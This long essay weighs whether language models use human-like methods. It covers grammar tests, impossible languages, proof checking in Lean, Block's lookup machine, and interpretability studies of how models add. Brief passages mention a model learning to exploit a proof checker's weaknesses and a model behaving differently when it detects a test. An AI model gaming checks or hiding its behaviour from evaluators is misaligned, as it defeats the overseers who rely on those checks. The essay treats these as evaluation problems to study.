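Much of Futrell and Mahowald's evidence concerns grammar. Researchers test a model's grammar by comparing the probabilities it gives to sentences that differ in one word, because probability also depends on how common the words are. GPT-2, an early language model, rates "Snails died the old" about 64 times as probable as "The ancient crustaceans expired", simply because the first uses more common words. After "The keys to the cabinet", GPT-2 prefers "are" to "is", although the nearest noun is singular.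 It chooses correctly in nearly all such pairs, while people asked to produce the verb get it right about 85 per cent of the time. To choose correctly this often, the model must be sensitive to which noun is the subject. For the separate question of how it works this out, Futrell and Mahowald rely more on interventions inside the models.

Resnik (2026), in *Are Language Models Models?*, objects to the term "model system" at each of Marr's three levels. At the hardware level, Resnik argues that the engineers who built neural networks stopped looking to biology long ago and pursued performance instead. Futrell and Mahowald accept that there are important differences at this level, but point to parallels between vision networks and the visual system, and between the design of language models and theories of human working memory.

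At the top level of analysis, which describes what a system computes and why, Resnik doubts that language has one elegant description, because evolution modifies what already exists. Even if models and people did compute the same thing, researchers would still have to connect that description to steps a brain could carry out in real time. Nair and Phillips (2026) raise a similar concern in *Across the Levels of Analysis*. They think word probabilities from language models are useful for research on how people read, but that explaining human prediction takes more than probabilities.

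The main disagreement is over the middle level, the method. Resnik imagines two aliens who spend a year reading nearly everything ever written and become brilliant conversationalists, and asks why anyone would expect their brains to work like ours. Resnik calls inferring human-like workings from human-like performance the "argument from amazingness".

Futrell and Mahowald say of the aliens, much as they do of the sharks, that studying them would teach us about human cognition "one way or another". It probably would, but this would be equally true if the aliens worked in a completely different way, so the argument gives us a good reason to study language models but not to expect them to arrive at similar methods to people. Resnik's comparison with medicine shows the same difficulty. Researchers study influenza in ferrets because they already know that ferret lungs work like human ones, but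 nobody has yet shown the equivalent for language models.

Resnik thinks convergence is less likely in language than in vision, because language breaks down into very distinct problems. Futrell and Mahowald reply by citing evidence that people handle sound, grammar and meaning together. If they are right, a learner has to satisfy all these demands at once, and fewer methods can do that. They concede that convergence might still not happen, and that only further research can settle the question.

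### Impossible languages

Linguists in the tradition of Noam Chomsky go further than Resnik. In *Large language models are not about natural language*, Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues (2025) call the models useless for linguistics. They argue that a model calculates probabilities over strings of words, while a human mind builds hierarchical structures, in which phrases contain smaller phrases. They also stress that children need very little input to learn a language, and that they go through stages of using constructions adults never use.

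Futrell and Mahowald answer that a system can learn from strings and still represent hierarchies. Children also start from a stream of sound, and nobody concludes that they can represent only sounds. Some grammars are both probabilistic and hierarchical. This seems right, and it means that only experiments can show what a model represents. The point about how children learn is harder to answer, because Futrell and Mahowald agree that models learn differently. But, as with chess openings, learning differently doesn't prove that models end up using a different method.

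Much of the argument has centred on "impossible" languages, which break patterns that all human languages follow. One such language might put the word for "not" after the third word of every sentence. Bolhuis and colleagues argue that if models learn these languages as easily as English, we can learn nothing from them about how children learn. Futrell and Mahowald ran an experiment with Kallini and others in which every impossible version of English was harder for models to learn than English itself. Bolhuis and colleagues reply that the hardest version had its words in random order and so wasn't a language at all. They also cite two later studies in which models did equally well on normal and reversed English. In *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, Bowers and Mitchell (2025) conclude from the literature that models often learn possible and impossible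 languages equally well, and that the impossible languages they find difficult are just more complex or random.

Both sides also cite a 2003 brain-imaging study in which people learned real rules of Italian and impossible ones. Futrell and Mahowald note that they learned the impossible rules about as quickly and accurately as the real ones. Bolhuis and colleagues note that a brain network including Broca's area, an important area for language, responded differently to the impossible rules. If both are right, people can learn an impossible language but use a different method. Models might do that too, so how well they learn impossible languages doesn't show which method they use for English.

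### Perhaps people follow fewer rules than they think

Human and machine methods could also be alike because human methods are less orderly than people suppose. People who know that a number is even if its last digit is even still often mistake 798 for an odd number, and many who classify it correctly say that it is "less even" than 400.

In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) cite these findings to suggest that both brains and artificial neural networks solve problems by matching patterns. In their account, a whole situation calls up a response from past experience, so details can change the answer even when they are logically irrelevant. Critics, by contrast, often say that language models merely match patterns, while people reason from an abstract understanding of the world.

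In one test question, Chicago is north of Ali, and Ali turns around. Is Chicago now north or south of Ali? It is still north, because turning around doesn't change Ali's location. The answer is the same if a painting, rather than Chicago, is north of Ali, so someone who applied this rule should find both questions equally easy.

Studdiford and Lupyan wrote 433 two-option questions about directions, positions and everyday causes and effects. Each of 142 people answered 55 of them. They got 71 per cent right on average, where guessing would give 50. They got 64 per cent right on compass questions about distant places such as Chicago, and 58 per cent on those about nearby things such as paintings. The margins of error overlap, so this difference is fairly weak evidence on its own.

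The proposed explanation also has a problem. A painting supposedly makes people think of a room, where nobody uses compass directions. Nearby things should then be easier when the question is about "in front" and "behind". But people did worse with nearby things there too, at 67 per cent against 75. (Studdiford and Lupyan's discussion states this result the wrong way round.)

Other changes of wording had far larger effects. When a story had coffee on the table and Ali turning on the stove, 79 per cent of people said that the coffee gets colder. When the coffee was replaced with stew, fewer than 1 per cent said that the stew gets colder. That difference is too large to be explained by confusion. Most readers probably assumed that Ali turned on the stove to heat the stew, which is a sensible way to understand a very short story. Studdiford and Lupyan admit that their questions are somewhat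 ambiguous. They also found that people who got a question wrong tended to make the same mistake when they saw it again, which rules out carelessness but not a different reading of the story.

The 46 language models tested had trouble with many of the same questions. The model that resembled people most, Gemma-4-12b, got only 61 per cent right. Its results correlated with people's at 0.89 across 22 groups of questions, though the match on individual questions was only moderate.

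They then intervened on the model's attention heads, the parts that carry information from one word to another. First they replaced a head's activity with its activity on a slightly different question. If changing "painting" to "mountain" affected that head more than changing "north" to "south", they classed it as sensitive to content. If it affected the head less, they classed it as sensitive to abstract structure. When they switched off the most content-sensitive heads, the model's answers quickly stopped resembling people's. Switching off the abstract heads reduced the resemblance less than switching off heads at random. The result held on average across 15 models.

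This is good evidence that the models' human-like answers depend on concrete details. It is less clear that people's answers come about in the same way, because nobody ran the switching-off experiment on people. Language models learn from human writing and may pick up human mistakes from it without using the method that leads people to make them. Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026), in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, recommend testing conditions for which rival theories predict different results. Here, researchers could add a sentence to the story saying that the stew is staying on the table. If people merely misread the story, their mistakes should largely disappear, but if the word "stew" itself misleads them, many should remain.

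If Studdiford and Lupyan are right about the models but not about people, models and people share only some weaknesses, and better models may lose even those. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 answered 90 and 87 per cent of the questions correctly, well above people's scores, and matched people's answers less closely because they avoided common human mistakes. Studdiford and Lupyan could not look inside these models, so they don't know whether the models reason more abstractly or just match patterns better.

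## The case that competence can be judged without knowing the method

Someone who only needs right answers may not care whether a model reasons abstractly or just matches patterns. We already judge people by their performance. Examiners who license pilots watch them fly, and senior surgeons watch trainees operate. They don't ask candidates to describe the steps in their heads, and candidates couldn't describe them all.

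The philosophical position called behaviourism is a stronger version of this view. According to *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it attributes understanding based on what a system can observably do rather than on any particular mechanism inside it. But one can judge competence by results without being a behaviourist. A hospital hiring a surgeon wants to know how the next operation will go, and it doesn't need a theory of understanding to judge that.

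### Is it a double standard to ask for more?

*Stop Demanding Mechanistic Understanding of AI That We Have Never Achieved*, a position paper from 2026, argues that we hold AI to a stricter standard than anything comparable. We give people high-stakes jobs because of how they behave, without scanning their brains. Doctors prescribe lithium and anaesthetise patients without a complete account of how either treatment works. The paper attributes the stricter standard for AI to "human exceptionalism". It proposes a contest in which any method of explaining a model has to forecast its behaviour under increasingly difficult conditions.

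A small trial compared forecasts based on a model's internal activity with forecasts based on its behaviour, using Gemma-2-2B-IT and two sets of factual questions. Forecasts were graded by Brier score, which measures how far predicted probabilities are from what happens, so lower is better. On unfamiliar kinds of input, forecasts from a simple probe of the model's internal activity scored 0.501, no better than chance, while forecasts from its behaviour scored 0.104. This is a reason for caution about trusting probes, but the trial covered only one small model and one simple probe.

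The comparison with medicine helps the argument less than it seems to. Doctors can rely on drug trials without knowing the whole mechanism because they have good reason to think the next patient's body works much like the bodies of the patients in the trials. To give a similar reason for AI, the position paper cites evidence that brains and language models share computational principles and ways of failing. If they do, exams that work for people should work fairly well for models too. But then the argument for ignoring methods depends on a claim about methods, and the evidence for that claim is mixed.

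### Could anyone understand the method?

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, doubts that anyone can fully explain a large model step by step. In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), he compares models to the weather, which meteorologists predict without following every molecule. A leading model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation short enough for a person to hold in mind might be a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte, about a billionth of the size. If such a short explanation were complete, Hendrycks argues, developers could probably have built a far smaller model. A short explanation has to leave out the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

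He also points to past disappointments. One popular technique highlights the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered to a network's decision, but the highlighting hardly changed when researchers replaced some of the network's layers with random values. A Google DeepMind team spent months tracing how a 70-billion-parameter model did one task, but their explanation fit less well when the task's format changed slightly.

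The record is a better argument than size, because an explanation can leave out nearly everything and still be useful. "It stores numbers in 32 bits" leaves out most of how the program that sums by formula works, but it is enough to predict that the program will fail on large numbers. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* replies to such doubts that networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, which should make them easier to understand. People did build the hardware and set up the training, but nobody designed the method that the training produced.

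Hendrycks still wants researchers to look inside models, but to study patterns of activity across many neurons instead of single neurons and circuits. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, put more weight on behaviour and consider internal methods too fragile to show whether a model has anything like beliefs or intentions. The two camps may disagree less than they seem to, because Sharkey and colleagues, who favour taking networks apart, define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict what it will do or achieve some other practical goal.

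### Answers that anyone can check

For some tasks, people can check each answer, so nobody has to predict how well the system will do. If a program reports that 8,051 is 83 × 97, anyone can multiply the two numbers to confirm it. It makes no difference whether the program found the factors by a clever method, by trying every possibility or by luck.

A recent example is the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which OpenAI announced on 26 October 2026. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle with a row of switches and a list of rules. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and is satisfied if at least one of those switches is in its named position. The task is to determine whether any setting of the switches satisfies every rule. Ten switches have 1,024 settings, and each extra switch doubles the number. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that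 no method could avoid exponential growth in solving time, although some methods were known to be faster than trying every setting.

OpenAI's model found an algorithm that does avoid it. According to Popular AI (2026), in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*, the machine-checked version gives a running time for n switches of at most a modest factor times

2 to the power O( n (log log n)² / √(log n) )

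The O means "at most a constant times". For large n, √(log n) grows faster than (log log n)², so the exponent becomes a smaller and smaller fraction of n.

Only a proof could show this advantage, because running the algorithm would never reveal it. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that even the best version in OpenAI's paper tries every setting unless the puzzle has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ switches or rules. That number has 39,457 digits, and no computer could store a puzzle that large.

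The proof came with code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check that every step of a proof follows from the definitions and the rules of logic. The formula for adding the numbers from 1 to n gives a simple example of such steps. It is right for n = 1, since 1 × 2 / 2 = 1. If it is right for some n, then adding n + 1 gives

n(n+1)/2 + (n+1) = (n+1)(n+2)/2

which is the formula for the next number. It is therefore right for 2, for 3 and for every number after that. These two steps cover infinitely many cases, which no amount of testing could do.

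The computer could check the model's proof without people having to understand it first. 许悦 (2026), in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*, reports that Impagliazzo found the first write-up completely unreadable. He, Paturi and Ryan Williams, another computer scientist, produced a clearer version before OpenAI published it, and a working group plans one that people can read in full. This order is becoming normal. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog by Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, describes researchers using Lean to claim a theorem before they have written it up in a way they can explain.

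### What the proof checker leaves open

Lean checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people still have to check that the statement means what they think it does. A valid Lean proof of the summing formula would cover whole numbers of any size, but the program that stores numbers in 32 bits would still fail at 46,341.

For the Exponential Time Hypothesis, Szeider found that the formal statement correctly expresses the intended result, though with a slightly weaker limit on the running time than the paper's. The weaker limit is still enough to refute the hypothesis. Other formal statements match their papers less closely. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, many of them with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematician's blog, warns readers to test AI-generated code before relying on it. According to a passage of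 the post quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), for around 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary, and OpenAI had never claimed that it covered more.

A proof may also rely on extra assumptions, called axioms. Lean's documentation warns that the checker cannot determine whether new axioms are consistent, and that a single false one would make it possible to prove anything. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends stricter checks for proofs that may be deliberately misleading than for those that may only contain honest mistakes. Stricter checks seem sensible for AI, since a model trained to get proofs past a checker might learn to exploit the checker's weaknesses.

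Even a perfect check of a proof reveals little about how reliable the prover is. Suppose a model finds a correct proof in only 2 per cent of its attempts. In 100 independent attempts, it has an 87 per cent chance of finding at least one, and the checker will reject the failures. Someone who saw only the accepted proof could not tell that the model usually fails.

Nobody refutes a famous hypothesis by luck, so the model's proof is excellent evidence that it can do some very hard mathematics. But the proof doesn't show what share of hard problems the model can solve, or how often it would give a wrong answer without a checker. It shows even less about whether the model would be any good at medicine.

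### What 300 clean trials show

Most tasks have no equivalent of Lean, but testers can often try a system on cases with known answers. If the system fails on a fraction p of cases, its chance of passing all of n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. At a failure rate of 1 per cent, its chance of passing all of 300 tests is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9 per cent, and at higher failure rates the chance is smaller. Statisticians therefore say that 300 tests without a failure put the failure rate below 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence.

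If a system completes n trials without failing, its failure rate is below about 3/n, with 95 per cent confidence. A system with failure rate p has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of passing all n trials. When p is small, that chance is close to e⁻ᵖⁿ, which is about 5 per cent when p is 3/n. Showing that a system fails less than once in a million cases would take about three million trials without a failure. With 300 trials, the limit is 1 per cent if there are no failures and about 1.6 per cent if there is one.

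The calculation doesn't depend on the method, so it works equally well for a surgeon and a neural network. But it requires the test cases to come from the same source as the cases the system will face. Suppose the formula program passes on 300 random numbers up to 46,340, and the tester concludes that it fails on less than 1 per cent of inputs. If users then enter random numbers up to 65,535, the program will fail on 29 per cent of them. A tester who had drawn from this wider range would almost certainly have seen a failure within 20 trials.

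A pilot's licence is a weaker precedent for judging competence by performance alone than it looks. Thirty flawless manoeuvres in front of an examiner would show only that the failure rate is probably below about 10 per cent, and no airline would accept a pilot who failed at one manoeuvre in ten. The examiner trusts a good candidate much more than that, partly because the candidate has already flown for many hours, and partly because the examiner knows that a person who can land in a crosswind at one airport can probably do it at another with differently coloured buildings. A neural network's skill might not transfer in this way. Some networks, for example, recognised fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them.

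Asking for more evidence from a machine is not always a double standard, and that evidence could still consist entirely of results. Software is easier to test than people because developers can run a program through millions of simulated flights and then install exact copies of it, whereas no two pilots are the same. It is difficult, though, to make the simulations enough like real flights.

### Block's lookup machine

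In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagines a machine meant to show that no amount of correct behaviour proves intelligence. A huge team writes down every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one side always replies sensibly. When an interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one and types the next line. After the interrogator's second sentence, it looks for conversations that begin with all three lines so far, and so on. The machine would reply sensibly to anything for an hour, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the intelligence in its replies is that of the people who wrote them.

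Block thinks a machine can be intelligent without working like a person. He says it would be chauvinism to deny that Martians are intelligent just because their minds work differently from ours. He claims only that some methods, such as looking up every reply, rule out intelligence.

The obvious reply is that nobody could build the machine. Block himself considers a rough estimate of 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences. If an hour's conversation contains a hundred sentences, there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. In *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, Shieber (2014) calculates how long such a machine could converse. At 200 words a minute and 5 bits of information a word, conversation carries nearly 17 bits a second, so each extra second multiplies the number of possible conversations by about 100,000. A store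 the size of the universe, packed as densely as Shieber thought physics could conceivably allow, would last about 37 seconds, or 27 after allowing for the time signals take to cross it. With a more realistic storage density and a radius of one mile, the store would last less than six seconds.

Block answers that the machine only has to be logically possible. This is a good answer to someone who defines intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly, because a definition has to hold in imaginary cases too, but a poor one to someone who merely treats a long, sensible conversation as evidence of intelligence. If a real machine talks sensibly for an hour, we can be sure it isn't looking up whole conversations. Aaronson (2011) argues more generally in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* that the time and memory a computation needs matter to the debate about machine minds.

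Some philosophers reject Block's conclusion even for the imaginary machine. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, points out that nobody would have to write the replies by hand, because an automatic procedure might turn an intelligent program into an equivalent table. That would make it less obvious that the table has no intelligence.

The physical limit on storing answers applies only to open-ended tests. A machine could pass an exam with 300 fixed questions by storing 300 answers, which would fit on a few sheets of paper. Block also suggests that a smaller table with some conversational tricks might do as well as most people, who get bored and stop paying attention.

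Another of Block's examples is more useful for judging competence. Jones plays chess against two grandmasters at once, with Black in one game and White in the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves to the other board. His moves are excellent, which is enough for someone who only wants excellent moves. But if one grandmaster goes home, Jones can no longer play. This is obvious to anyone who knows his method, but no one could have predicted it from the record of his games.

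### New cases that nobody can check

Suppose a government asks a model how to store nuclear waste safely for ten thousand years. No proof checker can confirm the plan, and nobody can wait to see how it turns out. There is also no set of similar plans with known results from which to draw 300 tests. The model may have done very well on engineering exams, but to rely on its plan, the government has to assume, even if nobody says so, that the method that produced those good answers will also work here.

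The government would have to make a similar assumption about a human engineer, but it would have better grounds for it. Engineers who pass their exams have usually learned principles that apply to new problems, and we know a good deal about how they go wrong. For a model, the grounds might come from its record on problems less and less like the ones it learned from, or from studying its internal workings. Even without a full account of every step, it would help a great deal to know whether the model had calculated the effect of groundwater or repeated a figure from a similar report.

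A model that behaves differently when it detects a test is an even harder case. 300 trials without a failure would be weak evidence of how it behaves in use, however carefully the testers chose their questions. *Aligning AI Through Internal Understanding* (2025) argues that tracing a model's internal steps can reveal deceptive reasoning that behavioural methods may overlook. Hendrycks's doubts about such tracing still apply, but more tests of the same kind wouldn't solve this problem, because the model could pass those too.

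## How people add and how language models add

Researchers have traced the steps inside language models in more detail for addition than for almost any other task, and psychologists have been timing people's sums for more than half a century. When people add in their heads, they often use methods other than column addition, which is the obvious human method to look for in a model. Schools teach column addition for use on paper, where you write one number under the other, start on the right and carry.

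### Adding in your head

People can add 36 and 59 in several ways. On paper, a pupil adds 6 and 9, writes down 5, carries 1, and adds 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. Someone working mentally might add the tens to get 80, add the ones to get 15, and then add the two results. Someone else might add 60 to 36 and take 1 away. A shopper who only wants to know whether £100 is enough can round up to 40 + 60.

Most of these methods still need smaller sums such as 6 + 9. *A Rule-Based Computational Model of Cognitive Arithmetic* (2017) recounts that when Guy Groen and John Parkman timed children on such sums in 1972, response times rose in a straight line as the problems got bigger, as you would expect if the children were counting on from the larger number at roughly 0.4 seconds a count. Adults' times rose by only about 0.02 seconds a step, which is too fast for counting because nobody can count fifty numbers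 a second. Groen and Parkman suggested that adults usually remember the answer. If adults remember it 95 per cent of the time and count the other 5 per cent, the average rise is 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02 seconds a step.

People generally take longer and make more mistakes on bigger sums, a finding that Mark Ashcraft and Edmund Stazyk later named the "problem-size effect". Memory alone could explain it, since people practise sums like 2 + 3 more often than sums like 8 + 9.

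Robert Siegler showed in 1987 that average solution times can support a method that children don't use on most sums. He asked young children after each sum how they had done it. They reported counting on from the larger number in a little over a third of cases. In the rest they remembered the answer, counted everything from one, broke the sum into easier parts or guessed. The counting-on model predicted their times well on the sums where they said they had counted on, and poorly on the others.

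Jo-Anne LeFevre and colleagues asked adults the same question in 1996. They said they remembered the answer to about seven in ten simple sums. For the others, they counted or changed the problem, for example by turning 9 + 6 into 10 + 5. They did this more often on larger sums, so part of the problem-size effect comes from switching to a slower method. These findings rely on people's own reports, but such reports agreed with response times in Siegler's study, which is a good reason to take them seriously.

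People also have a sense of roughly how big an answer should be. Stanislas Dehaene and Laurent Cohen described a man with brain damage who could no longer tell that 2 + 2 = 3 was wrong but still rejected 2 + 2 = 9. He is only one patient, but healthy adults reject an answer faster when it is far from the correct one than when it is close. They are also faster when an answer is odd and should be even.

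*Simulating Problem Difficulty in Arithmetic Cognition Through Dynamic Connectionist Models* (2019) found that students took longer to add numbers when there were more carries, even when the numbers were the same length. It timed 90 students on four-digit sums in binary. Few people have memorised any binary sums, though, so the students were probably working through the columns as they would on paper. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the column method people are taught than about everyday mental arithmetic.

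### 36 + 59 inside Claude 3.5 Haiku

The best-known account of how a language model adds comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. They built a stand-in for the model that replaces its neurons with 30 million features, which are easier to interpret because only a few are active at a time. They then traced how these features influenced one another on a given input, and checked the result by intervening on the real model.

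Researchers gave the model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 to find out what its arithmetic features respond to. The trace for 36 + 59 has two main parallel paths.

One path estimates the answer. Features that respond to the approximate size of each number feed a feature for "something near 36 plus something near 60", which activates a feature for "the sum is near 92".

The other path works out the last digit. It detects that one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, which activates a feature specific to adding numbers with those endings. That feature then activates "the sum ends in 5". Lindsey and colleagues compare such features to entries in a lookup table. The model has memorised the sums of single digits, as many people have.

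The two paths then combine. One favours answers near 92 and the other favours answers ending in 5, so 95 gets strong support from both. The nearest other numbers ending in 5, 85 and 105, are too far from 92.

Nothing in the trace corresponds to carrying the 1. The rough path estimates the size of the whole sum, including whatever the ones contribute, so no carrying is needed. The model still describes carrying the 1 when asked. If the rough path had come out near 88, the same combination would have favoured 85, which is also what a pupil gets by forgetting to carry. The wrong answer alone wouldn't show which mistake had produced it.

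### The same features in other places

Lindsey and colleagues found the "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" feature active in many texts that contain no written sum, which suggests that these features are not just a trick for passing arithmetic tests. In one table of astronomical measurements, a period began at minute 6, and earlier periods had lasted 38 or 39 minutes. The feature was active at the point where the model had to predict the end of the period, at minute 45.

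In another case, the model was completing a list of academic references and had to predict the year of an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal started in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers suppressed the 6-and-9 feature, the prediction changed. When they replaced it with the feature for two numbers ending in 9, the model predicted 1998, as expected if the feature supplies the last digit, since 9 + 9 ends in 8.

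The model can also use a sum without giving it as the answer. Given (4 + 5) × 3, it correctly produced 27. The features for 4 + 5 made 9 a more likely answer, but other features, which detected the remaining multiplication, led the model to use 9 as an intermediate step.

This flexibility resembles the way people use a memorised sum wherever it comes up. The model is also unlikely to be just recalling whole problems, since nobody would expect it to have stored *Polymer*, volume 36, as an addition problem.

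### Adding by turning dials

A second line of research concerns how models represent numbers. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) found that three open models, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, represent a number as a point on a helix, the shape of a spiral staircase. Each step up the staircase raises and turns you a little. If the staircase makes a full turn every ten steps, your height shows roughly how many steps you have climbed, and the direction you face gives the last digit of that number.

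The models' version makes several kinds of turn at once. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe a number a by its size and by a pair of values for each turning period T:

a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

That makes nine values. Each cosine and sine pair gives the position of a hand on a dial, and T is how many numbers fit round it. To add two numbers, you add their angles and ignore full turns. For 36 + 59, the dials work like this:

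| Numbers round the dial | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Total | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | the answer is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 360°, or 0° | it is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 540°, or 180° | it ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | it is 95 |

The other dials can correct errors on the last one, whose numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart. If the answer is 95 but the last hand stops 7 degrees short, at 335 degrees, it points to 93. Neighbouring digits on the dial of ten are 36 degrees apart, so an error of 7 degrees doesn't change the digit, and that dial still shows 5. The number nearest to 93 that ends in 5 is 95. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that the models use several dials for accuracy, much as people calculate with decimal digits instead of reading answers off a slide rule.

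A network doesn't need to contain anything that literally rotates. It can add two angles A and B by using the identity

cos(A + B) = cos A × cos B − sin A × sin B

For the dial of ten, A is 216° and B is 324°. The right-hand side is (−0.81 × 0.81) − (−0.59 × −0.59), or about −1, which is the cosine of 180°.

The evidence for the helix is strong because it includes interventions. The researchers gave GPT-J a sum with the wrong first number, replaced the model's internal state for that number with a complete or reconstructed state for the right one, and measured how far the score of the right answer rose. Copying in all 4,096 values of the complete state raised the score by 8.34 at the best layer. A state rebuilt from the nine helix values raised it by 7.21, and one rebuilt from nine non-periodic terms raised it by only 3.09. Helices fitted to the numbers in shuffled order didn't work.

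The evidence for the addition step itself is weaker. Kantamneni and Tegmark showed which layers of GPT-J take in the two helices and which output a helix for the sum, but they couldn't find the exact calculation in between, so the identity above is their hypothesis. They also found that the helix for the sum mattered less in Llama3.1-8B, and that helices missed some of what models use for tasks such as division.

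Circular representations of numbers, which work like turning dials, seem to be common in language models, but they may result as much from how text is prepared as from addition itself. Models read and write text in pieces called tokens, and a long number may take up several. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that when a network learns addition from scratch with numbers split over several tokens, each token of the answer is the remainder of a sum after dividing by 1,000, and this leads the network to learn circular representations. When the whole answer is one token, several strategies work, and which one the network learns depends on chance and the details of training. Part of the pressure towards circular representations therefore comes from how numbers are split into tokens, which has no equivalent in how people are taught to add.

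### Or a bag of rules of thumb

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models, a set that overlaps with Kantamneni and Tegmark's. They found a circuit that accounts for 96 per cent of Llama3-8B's performance on correctly answered arithmetic questions, then examined its neurons one at a time. About 200 neurons (1.5 per cent) in each of the middle and late layers were enough for the model to calculate correctly.

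Most of these neurons follow a simple rule. For instance, one becomes active on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of numbers in that range, which helps a little with 226 − 68 = 158. Other neurons respond when both numbers in the problem are odd, or when one of them falls in a certain range. Each slightly raises the score of the right answer, and these increases add up. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" and conclude that the models neither follow a robust algorithm nor simply memorise answers.

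The researchers counted a neuron as following a rule if more than 60 per cent of the relevant cases matched the rule. This standard is generous, but the result is hard to dismiss because 91 per cent of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation met it.

Whether a bag of rules counts as an algorithm depends partly on how "algorithm" is defined. If one neuron boosts answers from 90 to 99, another boosts odd answers and a third boosts multiples of 5, only 95 gets all three boosts. Rules like these can pick out the right answer every time. The range of problems they can solve matters more than what they are called. Column addition works for numbers of any length, whereas a collection of rules about ranges and last digits works only where training has supplied enough rules.

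### Looking for stages

A third account, from Yan (2025) in *Addition in Four Movements*, describes the order in which information appears, using probes fitted to all 32 layers of LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct. The form of the sum was readable first. Carries became readable from about layer 14 and almost perfectly so by layer 19, at about the same depth as the total. The separate digits of the total became reliably readable only around layer 28, and the model's leading candidate usually became the right answer only in one of the last few layers.

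Yan compares this to the way people break a sum into steps, but the order doesn't fit column addition very well. Someone adding in columns finds the digits one by one and has the total only at the end, while in the model the total was readable well before its separate digits. The carries were readable too, but that isn't decisive evidence of column addition, because they can be worked out from the two numbers and their total. As Yan acknowledges, probes can't show that the model uses the information they detect.

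### Bringing the accounts together

The dials and the rules of thumb are compatible in at least one model. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?"

One way to do this is with a dial of twelve months, each 30 degrees wide. August, the eighth month, is at 240°. Six months add 180°, which makes 420°, or 60° after a full turn, and that is February. Small networks that learn only this kind of addition do use such dials. *Assign and Add* (2026) found that the inputs to the neurons in one of them almost perfectly match a sum of two waves, one for each number:

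cos(2πkn/N + α) + cos(2πkm/N + β)

Here n and m are the two numbers, N is how many numbers fit around the dial, k sets how fast the wave repeats, and α and β shift it. Each neuron therefore responds to the positions of both numbers on the dial, and later steps can combine the outputs of many such neurons to produce an answer.

To find the month six months after August, Llama-3.1-8B adds 6 and 8 to get 14, using dials based on ordinary decimal numbers, and then converts 14 to February. It also arranges the months in a circle, but doesn't use the circle to answer the question. When the researchers copied the internal state from 6 + 8 into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. When they copied the state from six months after August into an ordinary sum, it tended to answer 14. When the model gave the wrong month, as it did for twenty months after October, the same test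 still revealed the right intermediate sum 63 per cent of the time. Some people also work out months this way, while others count through them on their fingers.

The model does the addition mainly in one layer, where the researchers found that 28 neurons, 0.2 per cent of the layer's total, perform most of the calculation. Switching off these neurons cut the model's accuracy on ordinary addition from 95 to 24 per cent, while switching off all the others in the layer cut it only to 86 per cent.

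The 28 neurons fall into groups, and each group handles a dial with 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 positions. Individual neurons resemble Nikankin and colleagues' rules of thumb. For example, one responds when the answer is odd and another when it is even. When both were switched off, the model shifted some probability from the right answer to neighbouring numbers. Together, the neurons in each group add up to a dial hand that points to the right remainder.

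This also fits what Lindsey and colleagues saw in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where one path finds the last digit, as the dial of ten does, and another finds the approximate size. But nobody has shown that Haiku's features are built from dials, and Feucht and colleagues warn against assuming that their mechanism exists in other models. They also had to exaggerate the dial positions tenfold to steer the model's answers, so other parts of the network probably contribute.

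### Where long sums go wrong

The models can mostly add the numbers discussed so far in one go. Longer numbers cause them a problem that people with pencil and paper don't have. Language models normally write an answer from left to right, but carries move from right to left. Before a model writes the first digit of 147 + 255 = 402, it has to account for the carry from the ones, which raises the tens from 9 to 10 and produces another carry. If it missed the carry from the ones, it would get 392.

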